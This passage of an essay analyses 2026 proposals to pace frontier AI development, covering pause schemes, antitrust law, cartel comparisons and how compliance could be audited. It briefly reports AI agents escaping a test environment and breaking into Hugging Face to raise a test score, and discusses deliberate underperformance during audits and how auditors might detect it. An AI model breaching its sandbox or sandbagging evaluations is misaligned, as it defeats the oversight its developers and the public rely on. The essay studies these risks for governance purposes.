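| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing, though it calls for audits | Six signatories | Unspecified | Unspecified | Company boards |
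| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Capability | Laboratories that agree | At each threshold | When the developer shows adequate safeguards | Unspecified |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | When training ends | After 14 days | Anthropic |

### A fixed pause and a conditional one

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. No leading laboratory stopped. The letter included no test for whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4.

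Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

That September, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a pause that would begin only when a test found dangerous abilities in a model. Developers or outside evaluators would test each frontier model for abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, withhold it from customers, restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Other developers would do the same with their similar models as soon as they learned of the failure. The first developer would then isolate the failed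 model, find out why it failed and try to make it safer. Work would resume once developers met agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or law. Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a model must be to fail and how similar another model must be to fall under the pause. They cite a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The experts did not have to agree on what "sufficiently" means, and a real dispute would begin with that question.

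As in Green and Porter's model of price wars, one bad signal would stop every firm, including the one that reported it and those that had done nothing wrong. The leading developer has the most to lose from a general pause, so it has the most reason to test its models less rigorously. A shared auditor that runs the tests and notifies the other developers directly would reduce this problem.

### Asking for the means to slow down

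By 2026 the developers' main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic made the call in an essay from its Anthropic Institute, where it also disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code.

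The American government had meanwhile begun to restrict releases. *OPEC for Tokens?* (divergentcompute, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary 30-day government reviews of new models for cybersecurity risks before their release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models, and customers began to regain access only on 1 July. OpenAI agreed on 25 June to offer its newest model first to government-approved customers.

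Company leaders disagreed about who should control releases. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block a model immediately, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could later become compulsory. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

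On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), one of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. A limit on releases alone would therefore not have prevented the break-in.

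A week later, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing later, with a third party to support it.

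The statement drew immediate objections, which The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the company leaders who had signed, "They could just stop." The signatories had already argued that competitive pressure prevents any one laboratory from slowing alone. Meta's position was less clear. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories talked about little except doom.

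### Three steps and an accord

Amodei's essay of 12 September turned this request into a three-step plan. First, each company gives outside evaluators employee-like access so that they can check its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

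Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that companies have done so. It does not mean halting training. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the preference for pacing over pausing to fatalism in the industry. If someone is bound to invent the technology eventually, an indefinite pause is impractical, but slowing progress somewhat might leave time to develop safeguards.

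Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not say how much slower progress would have to be. Suppose that at the present pace a dangerous level of capability is 12 months away. If developers cut the pace by a fraction a, they will reach that level after

12/(1 − a) months.

If developers cut their pace by a quarter, a year's progress would take four months longer. Halving the pace would add a year, and cutting it by two thirds would add two years. Amodei accepted that democracies cannot slow by more than their lead over China without falling behind, which limits how large a cut could be.

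The other leaders endorsed the essay within hours but were no more specific than it was. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Hassabis supported the direction but said the details needed work. Berkowitz pointed out that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start without waiting for the government. Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended on one another's cooperation and, to some extent, on regulation.

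The companies had also privately discussed creating a new safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Dave Karpf objected to leaving such decisions to the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

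What the companies signed on 29 September was much weaker than Amodei's second step. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI, bears the signatures of leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

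- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training as well as in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

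A company could satisfy all four layers while training new models as fast as it can. The accord might still make a later slowdown easier to police, since auditors would already be inside the companies.

### Two proposals on one day

OpenAI and Anthropic published more specific ideas on 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on thresholds for how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the thresholds could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say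 where to set the first threshold, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. For the speed limit, he wants companies to wait before they use a new frontier model in research on its successors. He suggested that the law set the wait at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic itself would wait 14 days as an experiment, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

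The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing a car from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so each wait costs them less than its full length. If research with the old model proceeds at a fraction v of the speed possible with the new one, a wait of w days repeated over g generations of models causes a total delay of

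g × w × (1 − v) days.

Häggström supposes that six more generations might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. If v is 0.5, six waits of 14 days would delay those systems by 42 days, and six waits of 90 days, as in the legal version, would delay them by 270 days, or about nine months. The delay would be shorter if the old model were nearly as useful as the new one.

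The two companies' proposals could fail in different ways. Anthropic's 14-day period ends whether or not researchers have found a problem with the model. OpenAI's thresholds stay in place until safeguards are ready, which could stop progress for years if the safeguards are hard to develop, or barely slow it if the laboratories set an easy standard.

### The "AI OPEC" debate

Axios and Martin both describe AI developers as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slower pace if the others did too but fears slowing alone. A cartel member that keeps to its quota while its rivals exceed theirs has the same problem, because its restraint does little to raise the price.

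Some critics go further and treat a slowdown as a way to keep prices up. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, accused the AI giants of wanting "cartel-like policy", Information Age reported. The newsletter divergentcompute makes the economic case in more detail, although it discusses the government's release reviews rather than a joint slowdown. It argues that reviews slow the arrival of better and cheaper models, much as OPEC controlled how fast oil reached the market but not how much was in the ground. Companies can then charge more for existing models and earn money from their data centers for longer. For three years the price of a given level of AI capability had typically fallen about fiftyfold a year, but in 2026 it had fallen by only about 6 per cent when the newsletter appeared.

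That evidence is weak. The price figure covers the whole year to date, but the reviews began only in June, and the newsletter itself lists other possible causes: maturing generations of models, a lower limit on hardware costs and changes in the mix of demand. A 30-day review also differs from an oil quota. If every model waits 30 days, customers get each one a month late, but new models still arrive as often as before. A review makes releases less frequent only if developers cannot work on the next model in the meantime. Anthropic's waiting period is closer to a quota because it delays the work that produces the next model.

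In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that the companies could form a cartel. She points out that Zuckerberg does not want to join one and that fierce competition seems to come naturally to technology executives. Zuckerberg did sign the White House Accord 12 days later, but it did not require Meta to withhold anything. Temperament is a poor guide to whether companies will accept limits, though, because the East Texas oilmen who asked their governor for martial law in 1931 had competed just as fiercely until the price of oil collapsed. A stronger reason to agree with Hoffman is that AI developers have not suffered such a collapse. Producers of oil, rubber and steel accepted limits when they were losing money, whereas AI companies would have to accept them while demand for their product was growing rapidly.

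### Differences between a cartel and a slowdown

A production quota limits output over a given period, while an AI slowdown delays the growth of knowledge. Oil that Texas did not pump in 1935 was still underground in 1936, and an OPEC+ member that pumps too much this year can compensate by pumping less next year. But a developer that trains a forbidden model cannot undo the violation by training less afterwards, because it can still build the model even if a fine takes away its profit.

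Companies and governments can withdraw a model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype after the Hugging Face break-in, and the Commerce Department kept Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the files needed to run it. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted frontier developers never to publish those files, and to stop publishing related research during a pause. A violation that is detected late thus does more lasting damage in AI than in oil.

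Cartel members also profit from cutting output because scarcity raises the price. Slower AI progress makes AI safer only if someone uses the extra time to study models and improve safeguards, and it delays any benefits of the technology. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his estimate a delay would harm many patients.

Finally, a cartel and a slowdown would benefit different people. A cartel's members gain at their customers' expense. The main benefit of a slowdown would be a lower risk of disaster, and most of the people who bear that risk are outside the AI companies. The developers would share that benefit and save some of what they now spend racing one another.

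Suppose a joint slowdown costs each of four developers 40 in delayed sales, saves each of them 10 in racing costs, and lowers the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. The disaster would cost each developer 1,000 and everyone else 100,000. Each developer gains 20 from the lower risk and 10 from the reduced racing costs, for a total of 30, but loses 40 in delayed sales. The public gains 2,000, before subtracting its losses from waiting for AI's benefits. The slowdown may be well worth having even though no developer would join it for profit.

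If the slowdown also lets each developer earn 15 more from its existing models, because better ones arrive later, each gains 45 in total and loses 40, so all four would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. The price effect that critics object to would then make the agreement attractive to its members, but it would not make them comply. If one developer kept racing while the other three held back, it would forgo 10 in savings on racing costs and, if each developer accounts for a quarter of the reduction in risk, face 5 in added danger to itself. But it would keep the 40 in sales and any customers it took from the others.

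The two companies have taken some steps alone. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic has its waiting period and six-week delay. These steps suggest that profit is not the companies' only motive, but the steps were short. Investors do not seem to have expected Anthropic's commitments to be expensive. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait, according to Parekh, whereas AI stocks fell in September after the leaders called for a slowdown.

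## Whether the law permits a joint slowdown, and who would gain from it

Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days before using a new model in its research raises no cartel question, because American law lets a single company work as slowly as it chooses. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to wait together, they might break antitrust law. Texas oil producers and New Deal manufacturers could limit output jointly because governments had ordered the limits or exempted the producers from that law. AI developers have no such protection so far, and critics object that granting it would entrench the companies now in the lead.

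### Two ways of judging an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover most business contracts, so courts judge most agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that once a plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the court will not consider any justification for it.

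Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the standard example is an agreement among competitors to limit output. Such an agreement does the same damage as an agreement on price. When the four firms in the earlier example cut their total sales from 64 units to 40, the price rises from 36 to 60, even if they never discuss prices.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits automatically "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The case concerned a cap on televised college football games. The Court instead applied the rule of reason, because colleges must agree on some matters to have a competition at all, but it still struck down the cap. AI developers would find it harder to argue for the rule of reason, since each can make its product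 without the others.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is beneficial, so the engineers could not argue that it was too dangerous for their industry.

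Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But a badly designed bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer, so the AI companies would have to persuade judges that the scale of the danger changes the law. They would probably have a better chance with a common safety standard, which a model could meet at any time, than with an agreement to halve the pace of progress. OpenAI's proposed thresholds resemble a standard in this respect, although they could stop development for years.

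### Enforcement creates evidence

Felstead's main argument is about how a pause is designed, and he applies it to Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which developers stop work on similar models after one fails a danger test. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure alone, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but there is also little reason to expect the others to stop.

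A formal agreement solves that problem, but courts may condemn it automatically. The companies would have to promise to stop, notify one another of failed tests, verify compliance and punish defectors. Each step would make a pause more credible, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. AI developers could not run a trustworthy slowdown without keeping records, which members of a secret cartel can try to avoid.

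Felstead thinks Alaga and Schuett's shared-auditor version is easier to defend, since each company would sign a separate contract with the auditor. But one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

The prospect of a lawsuit can deter companies from cooperating even if they would eventually win. Successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses, other customers may file class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. Felstead warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter even clearly beneficial joint safety testing.

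### The September lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies reached their agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay.

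The plaintiffs argue that competition would have improved the services faster, so a slowdown makes each subscription worth less. If 20 million people subscribe and slower progress costs each of them $1 a month in value, the damages are $240 million a year, or $720 million after tripling under antitrust law.

The plaintiffs would first have to prove an agreement, because companies that merely hold the same opinion or happen to act alike do not violate section 1. The leaders' public endorsements did not specify how much anyone would slow down, or when. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies then developed AI more slowly than they otherwise would have.

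American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would hurt their competitors. The plaintiffs say they object to what they consider a private deal, not to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" among these companies could be fatal to humanity. The companies had not commented when the Associated Press reported the suit the next day. The judge must decide whether the four plaintiffs may represent other subscribers, and such suits can take years.

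### What the Schiff-Banks bill would allow

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver limited to conversations would let companies compare test results and discuss a slowdown, but it would not protect an agreement to carry one out.

A bill before Congress goes further. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* with two members of the House. It would let companies share information and assistance about specified AI security risks, and agree to delay or limit the training, development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks.

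The risks covered by the bill include theft or misuse by hostile states, help with biological or other weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of the ability to monitor or shut down an AI system. The bill also covers AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement might therefore qualify, but a slowdown meant to protect jobs or give society time to adapt would not.

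The companies would have to notify the Justice Department of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction before they start, but they would not have to wait for approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of their action serving any other purpose.

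That test could be hard to pass. In the earlier example of four AI developers, a joint slowdown was profitable only because each earned more from its existing models. Under the bill, a company could lose its defense if internal emails showed that it had joined to earn that extra money.

The bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. It does not repeat this limit for agreements to slow down, which are instead subject to the exclusive-purpose test. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed that test or the agreement was likely to increase security risks overall. But if the companies passed the test, the department could not stop the agreement merely because it hurt a smaller rival. Rivals might not know the terms, because the bill keeps the notices secret.

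Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for the bill. One of its examples is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of copying their models this way. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that members had discussed how to identify distillation, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Releasing a new model only to trusted customers at first might delay the copying, but only if companies with similar models do the same, and an agreement to do so might count as an illegal limit on output.

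The article also considers government reviews of new models. A company that gives officials 90 days with a model instead of 30 could lose customers to rivals that release sooner, so several companies might want to agree on the longer period. Its writers work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, and they naturally emphasize the bill's safeguards. Commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, as they acknowledge, and an antitrust exemption would not address either.

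At one point in 2026, senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

### Other routes to permission

Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability would be the cleanest solution but is unlikely in the near term. Obeying such a law is not a conspiracy, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law could also cover developers that would never join a slowdown voluntarily, which neither an exemption nor official guidance can do.

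The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act sooner by publishing guidance. In late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors, and they have since asked for public comments on replacing them. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies can also review an individual plan in advance, but their answers often take months.

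Guidance from the antitrust agencies does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. In April 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. The Schiff-Banks bill borrows its approach from that law, which did not cover agreements to delay a product.

Antitrust specialists seem to prefer guidance all the same. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed experts about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that, after *Professional Engineers*, the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all. If that is right, guidance could reassure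 companies about joint testing but could do little to reassure them about a slowdown. The Chamber published selected answers without saying how many people it had asked, so they show little beyond a range of opinion.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act also lets the federal government organize and approve voluntary agreements among competitors to meet a threat to national defense, a term the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the approved plan have a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it to slow an industry down would depart considerably from that, and a court might doubt that Congress intended such a use.

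| Route | Could it cover a joint slowdown? | Protection from private lawsuits | Would it bind developers that refuse to join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law requiring a slowdown | Yes | Strong | Yes |
| Schiff-Banks bill | Yes, for listed security risks | If the companies prove their purpose | No |
| Agency guidance or review | Possibly | None | No |
| Defense Production Act | Uncertain | For conduct within an approved plan | No |

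### European law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the EU, wherever the companies are based. It lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" as examples, which describes a coordinated slowdown more closely than the Sherman Act does. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

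European courts do not excuse such agreements just because an industry has a good reason for them. In 2008 the Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors, who had far more slaughterhouses than they needed, to remove a quarter of their industry's capacity. The Court held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, even if the processors also wanted to rescue their industry.

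The treaty does, however, have its own exemption, which allows an agreement if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. The Commission counted customers' savings on electricity and the wider environmental benefit.

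AI developers could cite that decision, but they would have to show that slowing technical development promotes progress, and to put a value on reducing a risk that no one can measure well. Since 2004, companies have generally had to judge for themselves whether they qualify, although they can ask the Commission for informal guidance. The EU could also write a slowdown into legislation, as the European Community did with steel quotas.

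### Protecting the leaders

Many objections to an exemption concern who would benefit. Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulation. He thought the companies wanted "barriers to entry" that would protect their position. Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson heads one of the two agencies that would write any guidance, so his suspicion also makes guidance a less promising option.

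According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. This goes well beyond the waiver for conversations that Amodei had publicly requested. Critics also told National Public Radio that a slowdown could strengthen the largest laboratories while many others were trying to catch up (Allyn 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Aidan Gomez, who called the plan a cartel, runs one of those smaller companies.

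Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan would help Anthropic. The company wants the government to require the whole industry to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who depend on the AI companies to be either outmatched or hoping the companies will hire them.

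Ferguson and Karpf disagree about the remedy. Ferguson is wary of new regulation that would keep competitors out, while Karpf wants the government to regulate the industry more forcefully and stop letting companies shape the rules. Hanley and Rao reject the exemption but would still let companies hold safety talks under suitable rules.

Altman replied to Amodei that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting to build confidence in their safety practices. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If they are right, the companies can begin testing, auditing and setting standards now. But those activities carry much less legal risk than an agreement to slow down, so Altman's answer does not show that such an agreement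 would be lawful.

Another reply is that an exemption alone does not keep competitors out. In the four-firm market, the firm that stayed outside the agreement earned more than the three members. If only the leading AI companies slowed down, smaller ones would have a better chance of overtaking them. The leaders gain protection when the government also forces smaller companies to slow down or makes it more expensive for them to compete. Ferguson's suspicion of an exemption combined with regulation is therefore stronger than an objection to the exemption alone. But the rubber and tin agreements failed because they did not bind outsiders, and the compulsion needed to make a slowdown last could also protect the leaders.

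### Who would set the limits

The form of the limit matters as much as who must obey it. Suppose that one developer's best model scores 100 on some test of capability and gains 5 points a month, while a challenger's scores 80 and gains 7. The challenger closes a gap of G points in

G/[(1 − a)(f − g)] months,

where f and g are the challenger's and leader's normal monthly gains, and a is the fraction by which both cut their pace. Without a slowdown, it draws level in 10 months. If both halve their pace, it needs 20. An equal percentage cut therefore preserves the leader's position for longer, even though it sounds fair.

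A threshold has the opposite effect. If no model may score above 110 until its developer proves that it is safe, the leader reaches the limit in two months and has to wait there. The challenger catches up a little over two months later. But the cost of proving safety could restore the leader's advantage. A $50 million audit takes 0.1 per cent of annual revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, and 10 per cent at one that earns $500 million.

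Quotas based on past use would do the most to preserve the current ranking. If every developer could use 80 per cent of the compute it used last year, one that had used 1,000 units could use 800, and one that had used 200 could use 160. The smaller company could overtake the larger only by using its compute much better. Klöckner objected to its steel quotas for much the same reason.

None of the 2026 proposals settled who would choose among these rules. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, the companies that join an agreement would choose, and they would have an interest in picking a rule that favored them. Firms wrote the American industry codes in their own favor, though it was often the small, high-cost firms that did so. A public body could hear from smaller developers and customers before setting limits, and it could let companies behind the frontier catch up before the limits applied to them.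 The leading companies would then have less to gain from an agreement, so they would have more reason to refuse one unless the law required it.

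## Whether cheating on an AI slowdown could be detected

Someone would have to check that developers kept to the limits. Texas inspectors could measure barrels of oil, and customs officers could weigh coffee and compare it with the stamps on its certificate, but AI progress has no obvious unit. Developers and researchers have suggested counting inputs, such as computing power, or measuring what the finished model can do. Inputs are easier to count, but developers keep learning to build more capable models with the same inputs.

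### Computing power and chips

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform to train a model. An auditor can estimate it as

number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time.

Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. A developer with 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and one with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days.

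California's SB 53, an AI safety law passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit set at 10^26 would have missed those models.

Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Developers can also improve a model after its main training or let it reason longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing their rules on the size of the main training run just as companies were turning to these other methods.

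*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on watching large groups of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include Anthropic's largest ones, and that the most dangerous abilities may still take more compute. He also guessed that new methods had roughly tripled in 2026 what developers could achieve with a given amount of compute. If that continued every year, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to about 10^25 within two years to restrict the same models, and inspectors would have many more sites to watch.

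Inspectors can count chips, just as they can count barrels of oil. But a developer can use the same chips to train a new model or to serve customers with an old one, so limiting the number of chips would restrict both. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting how much of its compute a company uses to make AI more capable.

Under their plan, a company logs every job its chips run, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person or program responsible. It converts the hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more work per hour, and sorts the jobs by purpose. About every two weeks, it publishes the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not advance capabilities. An outside auditor checks the report. In their example, the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research falls from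 64 per cent to about 20 per cent under the slowdown, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. In a shorter post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year.

Such reports could reduce the detection lag to weeks, but the auditor would have to judge what each project is for. Dean and Larsen say they cannot draw a clear line between capabilities research and other work. They do not consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, though they think additional checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company capped at 15 per cent could use 21 per cent, two fifths more than allowed, without being caught.

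*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a way to avoid some of these judgments. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute, such as 25 per cent, for safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work. However, companies might keep their best methods out of this research, which would make it less useful for safety.

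### Releases and test scores

Model releases are the easiest events to observe, since companies announce them. But a developer can use a model in its own research without ever selling it. According to Faisal, only Anthropic's staff used the company's most capable system in early December 2026.

Test scores measure capability more directly, but each test becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. MMLU, a set of questions on academic and professional subjects, appeared in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9 per cent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 per cent. By 2025, a regulator relying on MMLU would have seen almost no further progress.

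The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many tests into one score and adding harder ones over time. Epoch AI used it to find that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024. The index is less precise for individual models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a likely range from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch estimates that the best models gain about 16.6 points a year, so this range covers about five months of progress. A developer could therefore be months ahead of its limit before its score made the violation clear.

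Companies might also deliberately make a model perform badly when auditors test it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested skills and by examining how the company had trained it. Auditors would need access to unreleased models to do this.

### The dispute over perplexity

Before a language model learns to hold a conversation or solve problems, its developer trains it to predict text. This first stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives a probability of p₁ to the first word that actually appears, p₂ to the second, and so on for n words, then

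loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If it raises that probability to one half, its perplexity falls to 2, which is better. Real models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.

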